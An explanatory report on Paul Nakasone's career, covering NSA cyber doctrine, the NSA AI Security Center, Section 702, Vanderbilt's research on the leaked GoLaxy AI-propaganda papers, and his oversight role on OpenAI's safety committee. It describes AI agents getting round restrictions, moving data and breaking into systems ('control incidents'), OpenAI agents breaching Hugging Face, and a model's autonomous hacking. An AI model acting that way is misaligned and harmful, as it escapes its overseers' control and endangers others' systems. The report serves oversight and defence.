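# Paul Nakasone and the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security

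## Who is Paul Nakasone, and what did he do about AI in government?

Paul Nakasone is a retired US Army general who ran the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command from May 2018 to February 2024. He is the founding director of Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security. He also sits on the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and on its Safety and Security Committee. He chairs the Nakasone Group, which he launched in August 2026 to advise governments, companies and prominent families on security (Edwards, 2026, *Nakasone Unveils National Security Advisory Firm*).

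Nakasone's best-documented step on AI in government was to announce, in September 2023, an NSA centre for protecting AI systems. He left office four months later. His reputation rests mostly on his earlier, more aggressive use of military hackers and his long public defence of a disputed surveillance law.

### The NSA, Cyber Command and the dual-hat

The NSA intercepts foreign communications, work known as signals intelligence, and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It groups both jobs under cryptology, the making and breaking of codes. Cyber Command, a military command, defends the armed forces' networks and attacks those of adversaries.

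The NSA and US Cyber Command often want different things from the same foreign computer. A spy who has broken into it wants to stay unnoticed for years, while a military commander may want to shut it down immediately, which would reveal the intrusion to its owner. Under the "dual-hat" arrangement, one officer leads both organisations and settles such conflicts personally. Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) lists that officer's responsibilities as cyber defence, cyber offence and the interception of foreign communications. Supporters value the speed of this arrangement, while sceptics worry that it concentrates power and that the chief might favour one organisation at the other's expense.

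Cyber Command and the NSA remain legally separate. In his statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee before taking the job, Nakasone (2018) stressed that each has its own authorities and oversight. The officer in charge of both answers directly to the defense secretary for Cyber Command and to an under secretary for the NSA. The arrangement continued after Nakasone left, and General Joshua Rudd took over both jobs in March 2026.

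Nakasone had led cyber operations before he took the post. He took charge of Army Cyber Command, the Army's part of the cyber force, in 2016, according to War Room's *Paul Nakasone* (2026), a biography from the Army War College's online journal. He also led Joint Task Force-ARES, which ran Cyber Command's campaign against Islamic State. In the task force's best-known operation, Glowing Symphony, American hackers broke into the accounts behind the group's online propaganda, deleted files and locked the administrators out. It was an early case of Cyber Command working for months against an active opponent, an approach Nakasone continued in his new post.

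### Persistent engagement

Persistent engagement is Cyber Command's doctrine of continuously contesting adversaries in cyberspace instead of only responding to attacks. Its premise is that most hostile acts online, such as stealing designs, probing a power company or running fake social media accounts, are too small to justify a war. A country that waits for an attack big enough to punish may wait forever while its rivals gain ground. In 2021, Nakasone described cyberspace as a place where states build up their own power and wear down that of others, according to *Nakasone says US works to stay ahead of cybersecurity curve* (Cronk, 2021). He had already said in his 2018 Senate statement that the United States must impose costs on adversaries through "persistent delivery of cyberspace effects".

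Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election was Nakasone's test case. According to Dartmouth College's account of his thinking, the two agencies he led asked what Russia would do in the next elections, and whether they should react or move first. He had wanted to know "who's doing the doing?" because he noticed a gap when he arrived, with some staff reporting on threats and others planning.

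His answer for the 2018 midterm elections was the Russia Small Group, a joint team from the NSA and Cyber Command. It came first when McLaughlin (2024), reporting for NPR, recorded his list of the crises of his tenure. The work went roughly in this order:

1. The intelligence side identified the people and networks behind Russian influence operations, meaning covert or deceptive campaigns to shape what people in a target country believe or do.
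2. Cyber Command sent specialists to Ukraine, Montenegro and what is now North Macedonia, with those governments' consent, to look for Russian intruders on local networks. It also began to post samples of foreign malware in a public database, so that security companies could block them.
3. In October 2018 The New York Times reported that Cyber Command was messaging individual Russian operatives to let them know that the Americans had identified them.
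4. On election day, and for about a day afterwards, Cyber Command cut the internet connection of the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company that had run thousands of fake American accounts around the 2016 election. The Washington Post reported this in February 2019, citing US officials, and President Trump confirmed the operation in an interview the following year.

The dual-hat made this sequence easier, since the officer whose analysts found the targets also commanded the people who acted on them.

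The operation worked in the narrow sense that the company went offline for a day or two, when false claims about the count could have done most harm. The wider claim of success is much harder to support. US intelligence agencies found no sign that anyone had altered votes in 2018, but they would have found the same if Russia had never planned to try. The operation also didn't deter Russia for long. After the 2020 election, the same agencies concluded that President Putin had authorised new influence operations. The evidence is stronger for disruption than for deterrence, but most of it comes from officials with a stake in the doctrine's success, and the operational records are secret.

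Jason Healey, a cyber conflict scholar at Columbia University, warned in 2019 that the doctrine's constant pressure might provoke adversaries instead of tiring them out, because each side could mistake the other's "defensive" intrusions for attacks and retaliate. Max Smeets, also a cyber conflict scholar, pointed out that hostile hackers often route their work through servers in friendly countries, so pursuing them can mean operating on an ally's network without asking. Defenders reply that this escalation has not happened. That is true of the publicly known operations, but the public record shows little about how adversaries have adjusted in secret.

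Nakasone used the same approach against ransomware gangs, criminals who lock up a victim's computers and demand payment. He disclosed that the government had taken offensive action against gangs abroad that hit American infrastructure, but gave few details. He calls this approach a "surge", a concentrated push by many organisations on one problem. He used the term for both ransomware and election security in an interview for The Record's *Former NSA head Paul Nakasone to helm national security institute at Vanderbilt*, and credited the results to partnerships with industry, universities and other agencies.

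### The AI Security Center

Those partnerships are also the model for his main initiative on AI. On 28 September 2023, at the National Press Club in Washington, Nakasone announced that the NSA would combine its scattered work on AI security in one AI Security Center. The NSA and Cyber Command had each reviewed how they would use AI. Matishak reports in *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says* that, according to Nakasone, one finding was a "clear need" to focus on securing it. Nakasone said the NSA had a particular duty to do this because it already oversees the security of the government's classified and military systems and has close ties to the companies that supply the armed forces.

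AI security means protecting AI systems from theft, tampering and misuse. Nakasone described it as "protecting AI systems from learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *NSA chief announces new AI Security Center* (2023). A model learns the wrong thing if someone slips corrupted examples into its training data. It does the wrong thing if it follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. It reveals the wrong thing if a user coaxes out secrets from the material it has seen. Nakasone also included the theft of the technology itself by foreign states. *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023), the Defense Department's own report of the event, records his warning that adversaries had spent decades stealing American intellectual property and would now try to "co-opt our advances in AI and corrupt our application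 of it".

He gave the centre a mostly advisory role. It would draw on foreign intelligence to learn who was attacking AI systems and how, then use that knowledge to develop best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks for government systems and defence suppliers. It would also help companies understand threats to their intellectual property. He did not say who would lead the centre or how large it might grow.

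Nakasone separated securing AI from using it, mainly by placing the AI security centre inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the NSA's office for working with private companies. He did so because he said AI security "is principally a cybersecurity responsibility". When an audience member asked about using AI to analyse threats, he treated that as a separate subject. The Associated Press reported him saying that AI already helped intelligence and defence agencies, but "our decisions are made by humans". Washington Technology's *NSA to stand up AI security center* (2023) includes his remarks on both subjects. He said that American agencies were building AI into their defence systems and that adversaries would probably start looking for weak points in those systems.

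Some coverage missed this distinction. Clark's report opens by saying the centre would "oversee the development and integration" of AI in national security systems, which sounds like control over how agencies adopt the technology. In the quoted remarks, Nakasone spoke more narrowly of promoting *secure* development and adoption, and the centre's placement in a cybersecurity office supports the narrower reading.

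Nakasone left office on 2 February 2024, so the centre published most of its work under his successors. The centre's first guidance, which the NSA issued with partners including the British and New Zealand cyber agencies, dealt with organisations bringing AI systems into their own networks. In May 2025, the NSA (2025) and other agencies released advice on protecting the data that developers use to train and run AI.

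The centre is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, because the federal government took up President Trump's term for AI. Trump began using "super intelligence" in September 2026 (Croxton, 2026, *'Super Intelligence'*), although some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). The centre's substance has changed less, and the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page keeps Nakasone's "learning, doing, and revealing" formula almost word for word. According to the page, unlike in ordinary cybersecurity, defenders must protect the whole process of making a model, from the training data and software to the finished model and its abilities.

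The centre's most recent guidance goes beyond the threat that Nakasone stressed in 2023. On 20 October 2026 the NSA (2026) joined the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and others in publishing ten practices for handling "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant real-world actions that its user did not intend, such as getting round restrictions, moving sensitive data or breaking into other systems. Nakasone's announcement focused on foreign spies and thieves, whereas a control incident can come from the model itself, with no outside attacker. His phrase about AI "doing the wrong thing" is broad enough to cover such incidents, but nothing in the reports of his 2023 speech suggests that he had them in mind.

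It is hard to judge from publications how much the centre has achieved. The October guidance "strongly encourages" organisations to adopt its practices, but private AI developers are free to decline. The centre's work with classified intelligence is not public.

The AI Security Center's place in the agency is also in doubt. In September 2026 the NSA began replacing its directorates with five "mission centers", including one for cybersecurity and one for AI. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that the fate of the center's parent, the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, was unclear. If the security work moves to the new AI center, it will sit closer to the people who use the technology, an arrangement Nakasone decided against. Otto (2026) reported in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'* that he has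 called the overhaul "probably necessary".

### Section 702

Outside security circles, Nakasone is associated more with surveillance than with AI. *Reforming Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Section 702, which Congress passed in 2008, lets the NSA collect the emails, calls and texts of specific foreigners overseas, including messages carried or stored by American companies. The government doesn't need a warrant for each target because a special court approves the general rules instead.

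The dispute is mostly about Americans. The law forbids the NSA to target them, but when an American writes to a foreign target, the NSA collects that message too. Agencies, especially the FBI, can later search the stored messages for an American's name or address. Critics call this a "backdoor search" because it gives agencies private messages that they would normally need a warrant to obtain, and the surveillance court had repeatedly found that FBI staff broke the rules for such searches. Croner (2024) noted in *FISA Section 702's Challenging Passage to Reauthorization in 2023* that the objections go back to the law's beginnings and also concern the privacy of foreigners.

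Section 702 lapses unless Congress renews it, and Nakasone campaigned for renewal through his last year in office. In January 2023, he spoke at a public forum held by the government's privacy watchdog (Nakasone, 2023, *Keynote Speech by GEN Paul M. Nakasone*). That August, he called the provision "perhaps our most important authority", as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Despite Some Flaws, the U.S. Needs Section 702*.

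His best-known statement appeared in The Washington Post on 14 February 2024, twelve days after he stepped down. In *What worries me most after five years as leader of the NSA*, Nakasone (2024) wrote that his greatest worry was that Congress might let Section 702 expire, or renew it with "crippling restrictions", and so blind the country to the threats people expected him to name, such as China and Russia. He wrote it in his official capacity while still in office, so it gives the agency's case as well as his own.

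The most important restriction in the debate was a warrant requirement for searches about Americans. The House rejected it in April 2024 on a 212–212 vote. Congress then renewed Section 702 until 20 April 2026, with other changes. Just Security's *A Response to the Brennan Center's "Myths and Facts" on Section 702* (2026) discusses that deadline.

Nakasone made the case again as a private citizen in *Avoiding Another 9/11*, where he asked for a "clean" renewal, one without new limits. He argued that all three branches of government oversee the programme, that it collects on chosen targets and not in bulk, and that a lapse could leave gaps that lead to an attack, after which a frightened government might seek broader powers. The last point is the most interesting because it defends the law on civil liberties grounds. The second is accurate about how the NSA selects foreigners, but it does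 not address the critics' main complaint, which is about what agencies may do with Americans' messages once they hold them.

Four months after the Post article, Nakasone joined the board of OpenAI, which stores the private conversations of a very large number of people. Opponents of NSA surveillance already knew him for arguing against tighter limits on searching such material.

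## What does the Vanderbilt institute do on AI and cyber security?

On 8 May 2024, Vanderbilt University in Nashville, Tennessee, announced that Nakasone would lead a new Institute for National Defense and Global Security. He started work at the university in June, the same month he joined OpenAI's board. Vanderbilt launched the institute on 18 September under its present name, the Institute of National Security.

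The institute's most important AI research is on the GoLaxy Documents, 399 leaked pages in which a Chinese company describes a system for AI-driven propaganda. The documents are good evidence of what the company wanted to build but much weaker evidence of what it used. The institute has also published policy papers and is building a tool for studying AI-written propaganda, but much of its other AI activity is teaching and events.

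### Origins, staff and money

Vanderbilt already hosted the Summit on Modern Conflict and Emerging Threats, an annual meeting of military and intelligence leaders, before it founded the institute. Nakasone gave the keynote in 2023, while he still ran the NSA. According to Vanderbilt University's *New Institute of National Security to counter threats, cultivate leaders*, the institute grew out of the summit and aims to help the government and military deal with new threats and to train future national security leaders.

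According to Vanderbilt University's *Retired General Paul Nakasone named founding director of Institute of National Security*, the institute's four tasks are to develop solutions with government and companies, teach students and working officials, bring experts together, and advise security leaders on classified and unclassified projects. Some of the classified work may never become public.

The institute is part of the School of Engineering but involves staff from across the university, including law, medicine and business. Nakasone is also a research professor of engineering and a special adviser to the chancellor, Daniel Diermeier. Douglas Adams, a professor of civil and environmental engineering, became the first executive director. Charles Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command who helped defend the 2018 and 2020 elections, is a visiting professor, according to the institute's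 *Our Community*. Sandeep Neema, a computer scientist who studies autonomous software agents for cyber defence, is an adviser.

The first money came from Discovery Vanderbilt, a research initiative of the provost's office. The university announced a gift to the institute in September 2025, and the summit became the Asness Summit in 2026. The institute also has a $2.5 million grant from the William & Flora Hewlett Foundation, mainly for research on AI-driven influence operations. The grant runs from October 2025 to October 2027, according to the institute's *Vanderbilt University Institute of National Security Awarded $2.5 Million Grant* (2026).

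### The GoLaxy Documents

Brett Goldstein runs the Wicked Problems Lab, which the institute launched in February 2025 to produce practical advice on hard security problems. Goldstein, a computer scientist, used to direct the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon technology team. In April 2025, while he was at a conference, a trusted colleague sent him a link. As The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* recounts, he checked it for malware, then found a cache of PDF files in Mandarin, with technical diagrams and photographs of prominent Americans. He pasted passages into a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to find out what he had.

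Goldstein then brought in Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin and has lived in Taiwan. Benson was "very skeptical" at first, but the two came to believe that these were internal papers from GoLaxy, a data company in Beijing. GoLaxy is a spin-off from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, and tracks public opinion for businesses and government offices. It is one of many firms in a large market. Ohlberg (2026) explains in *Outsourcing Influence*, a study for the German Marshall Fund, that Chinese officials' careers suffer when online anger gets out of control, so thousands of government offices pay companies to watch for it.

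Goldstein and Benson announced the find in August 2025 in a guest essay for The New York Times. The Salt Lake Tribune also published the essay, as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025). New York Times reporters reviewed the papers themselves for a separate article, *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). On 8 September the institute put the archive online so that journalists and policymakers could check the evidence directly.

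The source of the leak is uncertain. The Times reported that it appears to be a disgruntled employee, upset about wages and working conditions. The case that the papers are genuine is circumstantial but fairly strong:

- When the Times asked GoLaxy for comment, the company began removing references to its national security work from its website.
- Former US officials told the Times that American spy agencies had information confirming the company's partnerships with Chinese intelligence and security agencies.
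- Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, traced four social media accounts to GoLaxy with confidence. Company engineers whose names and photographs appear in the papers had followed or befriended two of them, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026).

Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) noted that the outlet could not independently verify the papers, which the institute had not yet released.

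Even if the papers are genuine, their claims may not be true. Some of the papers appear to be pitches that GoLaxy's staff prepared for senior figures at the Academy of Sciences, and people tend to exaggerate in pitches.

### How the system is said to work

GoLaxy's name for its product is the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. According to the papers, it works in four steps:

1. **Collection.** The system gathers posts and user data from Chinese and Western platforms, including 1.8 million articles a day from WeChat, as well as posts from X and Facebook. It tracks which political stories are spreading and what position the major accounts take on them.
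2. **Profiling.** It picks out the people who matter in a debate and builds a psychological profile of each, covering their values, beliefs, emotional tendencies and weak points.
3. **Writing.** AI tools draft posts and longer articles, then rewrite them in different styles to suit particular audiences.
4. **Distribution.** Hundreds of fake accounts on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and elsewhere publish, comment and repost automatically, under the control of one central dashboard.

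Older influence operations needed far more labour, and their targeting was less precise. Russia's campaign in 2016 depended on dozens or hundreds of people writing fake posts, sometimes in halting English. Goldstein told The Record that a decade ago he would sort people into groups using 10 or 20 variables, such as region, income and politics, and that this was "considered good enough". GoLaxy's stated aim is to tailor a fake persona to a single target.

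In Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025), Benson said people used to think that cost, scale and human labour limited the reach of propaganda, but the discovery "showed those limits no longer apply".

In the papers, however, GoLaxy's staff describe creating convincing fake accounts as a bottleneck. Social media companies look for signs of coordination, such as many accounts sharing a device or an internet address, so GoLaxy gives each fake person a separate device, a foreign phone number, a stable internet address and a consistent time zone. This makes the accounts harder to catch but, as Ohlberg points out, also harder to run in large numbers. She adds that GoLaxy struggled to create personas on Facebook and was short of money. Generative AI has made the writing cheap, especially in foreign languages, but a campaign also needs accounts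 that don't get removed, and those still take time and money.

### What GoLaxy planned and what it did

Goldstein and Benson wrote in their essay that AI-driven propaganda is now "operational" and that GoLaxy "has already deployed its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan". Vanderbilt was more cautious in its own news story, writing that the company "apparently deployed" such campaigns. The evidence of deployment differs between Hong Kong and Taiwan.

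**Hong Kong** provides the strongest evidence that GoLaxy put its tools to use. In 2020 China imposed a national security law on the city and cracked down on dissent. According to the papers, GoLaxy sifted 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter accounts to find about 3,000 key people and more than 100 opinion leaders, then used fake profiles to counter criticism of the law. Goldstein and Benson link GoLaxy's public platform to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese AI model released in January 2025, but most of the dated papers are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. GoLaxy had neither that model nor anything comparable when it worked in Hong Kong in 2020. The episode is evidence of large-scale targeting with fake accounts, which is serious, but it doesn't show that AI personas were holding convincing conversations.

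For **Taiwan**, GoLaxy's database held about 23 million household registration records, roughly one per resident, and 170 detailed files on politicians. In the weeks before the January 2024 election, GoLaxy reported tracking 634,448 pieces of online content in seven days. The company also recommended messages that would exploit divisions among Taiwanese voters. The Times found it unclear whether GoLaxy then used GoPro to generate and spread propaganda automatically.

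Other Taiwan projects appear in the papers only as plans. One was to sort people in the news into four groups (hardliner, friendly, swing and objective), with at least 1,000 key people in each. Another was to create at least 100 virtual personas that could chat in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English. Doublethink Lab could confidently attribute only four accounts to the company, though there are probably more, since GoLaxy designs its accounts to avoid detection. But Ohlberg reports that researchers have found that the accounts identified in the files are at an early stage and don't yet seem to be part of sophisticated campaigns, and that fully autonomous systems still seem to be mostly in testing.

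The papers list profiles of more than 2,000 American political and public figures, as well as 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters. Former officials told the Times that the government had seen no evidence of GoLaxy running influence operations in the United States. It is unclear how detailed the profiles are or what GoLaxy does with them.

The most quoted number, 117 members of Congress, is uncertain. The Times describes them as current and former members and says that all the representatives listed in the papers were Republicans. The Online Citizen describes a dashboard with data on all members of the *117th Congress*, which sat from 2021 to 2023 and had several hundred members. The figures may come from different papers, but the matching number suggests that someone may have misread the Chinese.

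GoLaxy says it provides business intelligence. It denies building a bot network or psychological profiling tools, doing work related to Hong Kong or Taiwan, and having any affiliation with a government body. The last denial is the least believable. The Academy of Sciences founded the company, and Sugon, a state-controlled supercomputer maker, has invested in it. The leaked client list includes a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan, and according to Ohlberg, GoLaxy had itself publicly listed security and military bodies among its clients. Its denial that it ran campaigns is harder to disprove, because the papers contain no examples of the AI conversations that Goldstein and Benson describe.

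There is even less evidence that the campaigns worked. During China's Covid lockdowns, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of the government's pandemic policy, but public opposition eventually forced the government to abandon it. In Taiwan, the party that Beijing opposes kept the presidency but emerged weaker, and former officials and experts disagree about whether Chinese influence operations contributed. An election result has many causes, so it is very hard to isolate the effect of some fake accounts. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher who studies online manipulation, discussed this measurement problem with Goldstein and Benson on the *Scaling Laws* podcast (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025).

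James Mulvenon, who has long studied Chinese information operations, calls GoLaxy "an incredibly important company". But he told the Times that good examples of success are scarce and that he doubts whether China can deliver what it promises.

Goldstein and Benson's warning is therefore reasonable as a forecast, and models have improved a great deal since GoLaxy's staff wrote most of these papers. But the warning overstates what the evidence shows GoLaxy had already done. The institute still deserves credit for publishing the archive, because the sceptics have drawn many of their best arguments from it.

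### Other research on AI and cyber security

The Lab can't count on another leak, so its next large project, the Synthetic Information Filtering Testbed (SIFT), is one it can build itself. SIFT is the main project under the Hewlett grant. In its design, an AI system first writes messages that imitate a hostile influence campaign. Researchers then mix these into real online conversations and test whether software can pick them out. Finally, the system looks for patterns that connect the messages, to reveal the network behind them.

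In a testbed like this, unlike in studies of real campaigns, the researchers know which messages are fake, so they can measure how often a detector is right. But a detector that learns to spot the Lab's imitations may miss messages from real campaigns. The GoLaxy archive is little help in checking this because it has no sample conversations to compare. SIFT is so far only an announced project, which the institute has promised to make available to others by the end of the grant in October 2027.

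The Lab's main AI publication of 2026 is a white paper on "AI resilience", published on 30 September. According to the institute's summary, national security agencies have broad principles for using AI but need more practical guidance on how to test, deploy and adapt it. The white paper calls for a "living, evidence-based field guide", which its editors would keep updating. The proposal is sensible, but most of its value will depend on whether the guide is published and agencies use it.

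The Lab's other papers are mostly policy advice. Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *Wicked Problems Lab* lists these on AI and cyber security:

- *China Surveillance Moves Overseas* argues for stronger US export controls to counter the spread of China's AI-enabled surveillance systems to other countries.
- *Dominating the Digital Space* proposes a national strategy against cyber aggression that involves the whole of society.
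- *See Something, Say Something in a Digital Age* proposes a new framework for reporting digital threats.

A 2025 paper on nuclear deterrence also considers how autonomous systems and cyber deception change the risks.

### Briefings, summits and teaching

In November 2024, two months after its launch, the institute briefed congressional staff on AI. These staff draft bills and prepare members for hearings, so a briefing can reach lawmakers more directly than a paper.

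The summit reaches a wider audience. AI dominated the meeting on 10 and 11 April 2025, where Diermeier called AI a defining challenge for American leadership. Lakshmi Raman, who directed AI work at the CIA, described how the agency was adapting to the technology. According to the institute's account, the theme that most clearly united the panels was that human judgment becomes more important as AI grows more powerful and autonomous.

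Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the opening keynote by video. The institute advertises its events as a "trusted, neutral space", but its director helps oversee OpenAI. That connection doesn't mean the discussion was biased, but listeners should know about it.

The 2026 summit, on 23 and 24 April, examined the broader subject of how AI, drones and cyber weapons allow smaller actors to challenge more powerful countries. The institute announced General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as the headline speaker and Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, as another keynote speaker.

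The institute has expanded its teaching quickly. It launched a minor in national security in September 2025, and in spring 2026 the political science department, in partnership with the institute, introduced a major that combines international relations and strategy with technical training. The institute also runs a fellowship programme that connects students with people who have worked in fields such as intelligence and cyber security. Its newest project is the Autonomous Warfare Challenge, a national contest in which teams of undergraduates design ways for soldiers, drones and other autonomous systems to work together. The contest offers $20,000 in prizes, and the institute scheduled its launch for 18 November 2026 in Washington.

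These programmes address a shortage of cyber security workers. In 2024 a Biden administration official estimated that about half a million cyber security jobs in the United States were unfilled. But Axios' *Vanderbilt Institute of National Security launches fall lecture series* (2025) noted that Vanderbilt's top competitors have had decades longer to build their expertise.

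## What is his role at OpenAI, and what power does it carry?

Nakasone is a director of OpenAI and a member of the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees safety and security across the organisation. The SSC can demand information from OpenAI's managers and can delay or halt a model's release. But the managers make the release decisions, and OpenAI's published rules don't require them to get the committee's approval first. The committee's proceedings are confidential, so outsiders don't know whether it has ever stopped a release or what Nakasone has argued for in its meetings.

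### The appointment and its critics

OpenAI (2024) announced the appointment on 13 June 2024 and said that joining the SSC would be his first priority. It gave two reasons for choosing him. The first was the need to protect its supercomputers, its customers' data and its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it, and can try to remove its safeguards. The second was that OpenAI wanted his help in working out how AI can detect and respond to cyberattacks, especially on frequent targets such as hospitals, schools and banks.

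Privacy campaigners saw a different motive. Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked documents about the agency's mass surveillance in 2013, called the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on Earth" and told people never to trust OpenAI or its products. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, said drily that AI's biggest use would be mass surveillance, so appointing a former NSA chief made sense.

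Snowden offered no evidence of a plan to share users' data. The critics relied on Nakasone's record, which included his campaign to renew Section 702. In a letter that Senator Ron Wyden published in January 2024, Nakasone also confirmed that the NSA bought records of internet traffic without a warrant, including some traffic within the United States. People tell ChatGPT things they would tell almost nobody else, so its logs would reveal far more than those records.

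The case for Nakasone is that foreign governments want OpenAI's technology, and few people know more than he does about how states steal technology. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from staff discussions but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

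Snowden's charge is hard to reconcile with what directors do. They supervise managers and don't normally handle customers' data. A government that wants someone's chats can serve a legal order on the company, whoever sits on its board. The more serious worry is that a director can influence how hard the company fights such orders.

The case for Nakasone also has a gap, because a company can get security advice without giving anyone a board seat. When OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, it was already taking advice from Rob Joyce, who had led the NSA's cybersecurity work under Nakasone (OpenAI, 2024). A director adds authority that an adviser lacks, because a board can overrule managers who skimp on security.

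### How the SSC gained its powers

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, two weeks after the leaders of its long-term safety team resigned. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. It also had little independence, because some members were helping to review their own work. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its four directors, and its other members included five senior employees, among them the heads of security and preparedness. Its first task was a 90-day study of OpenAI's safeguards, and Nakasone joined the committee about two weeks into the study.

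OpenAI published the results on 16 September 2024 in *An update on our safety & security practices*. The SSC became an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman left it. The other members were Nakasone; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

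Managers would now brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. The committee could, "along with the full board", delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the safety concerns. That wording left it unclear whether the committee could delay a release alone.

The study also recommended tighter limits on what employees can see inside the company, more staff for round-the-clock security, and possibly a centre where AI companies could share information about threats. Such a centre would resemble the partnerships Nakasone promoted at the NSA, but OpenAI attributed all the recommendations to the whole committee.

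The SSC's legal position changed in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the reorganisation, but they let it go ahead in exchange for commitments. According to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), the central commitment is that decisions about safety and security must put those concerns before financial considerations.

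The SSC is now a committee of the Foundation's board. Under the agreements, it can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he can attend the company's board meetings as an observer and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions. The other three members, including Nakasone, also sit on the company's board, so they help run the business whose releases they may have to halt.

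Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. If so, the main change is that OpenAI would find it harder to take those powers away, because a company can rewrite its own policy freely but risks a legal fight if it breaks a promise to two attorneys general. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit that has often criticised OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire its own staff, but said the commitments might turn out to be just "words on paper".

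In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board. He helped develop a way to train AI models on human feedback and later tested frontier models for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and he wrote that joining the board did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices.

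Christiano also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That is a good standard, but outsiders can't apply it to the SSC while its proceedings stay secret. Even its membership is hard to confirm. O'Brien named Nakasone as a member in November 2025. The Foundation's announcement of Christiano's arrival names only Kolter among the existing members, but it doesn't mention anyone leaving.

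### How OpenAI decides to release a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own set of rules for which safeguards a model needs at each level of dangerous capability. It covers biological and chemical capabilities, cyber security, and AI that improves AI. It addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

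A model is rated High if it significantly increases an existing danger of that size, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model is rated Critical if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must then also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

A release decision goes through these steps:

1. Staff test the model and send a report on its capabilities to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from across the company.
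2. The group judges whether the model has reached High or Critical. It can ask for deeper tests first, such as attempts by outside experts to misuse the model.
3. The group reads a further report on the planned safeguards, then recommends release, more testing or stronger protection.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains.
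5. The SSC can review the decision and demand more information. The board can reverse it.

The advisory group is a weak check on management. Management appoints its members to one-year terms and can make decisions without it. OpenAI says the group has no power to "filibuster".

The SSC is a stronger check, but a release goes ahead unless the committee or the board steps in. The committee therefore needs full information early. Most of that information comes from the managers whose decisions it checks, which is why Calvin's point about staff matters.

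The SSC also has less control over the rules themselves than OpenAI first suggested. In September 2024, OpenAI said the committee would approve a new, integrated framework for launches. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the advisory group reviews proposed changes and management decides on them, while the SSC keeps its usual oversight role.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, was the hardest public test of this process so far. It was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, for its hacking ability. The rating applies to a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

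The evidence for the rating was strong but not uniform. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model worked unaided for 29 hours to break into a version of a widely used browser that lacked some of its normal protections. It broke into the official release after 12 more hours. Irregular, an outside security company, tested whether Astra could find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI cautiously chose the higher rating anyway.

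In this situation, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused only some training, for two weeks, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. Because it announced both judgments at once, OpenAI can argue that the rule never required a full halt.

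OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August it said it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In its two main statements on the release, OpenAI cited the framework but did not mention a new version.

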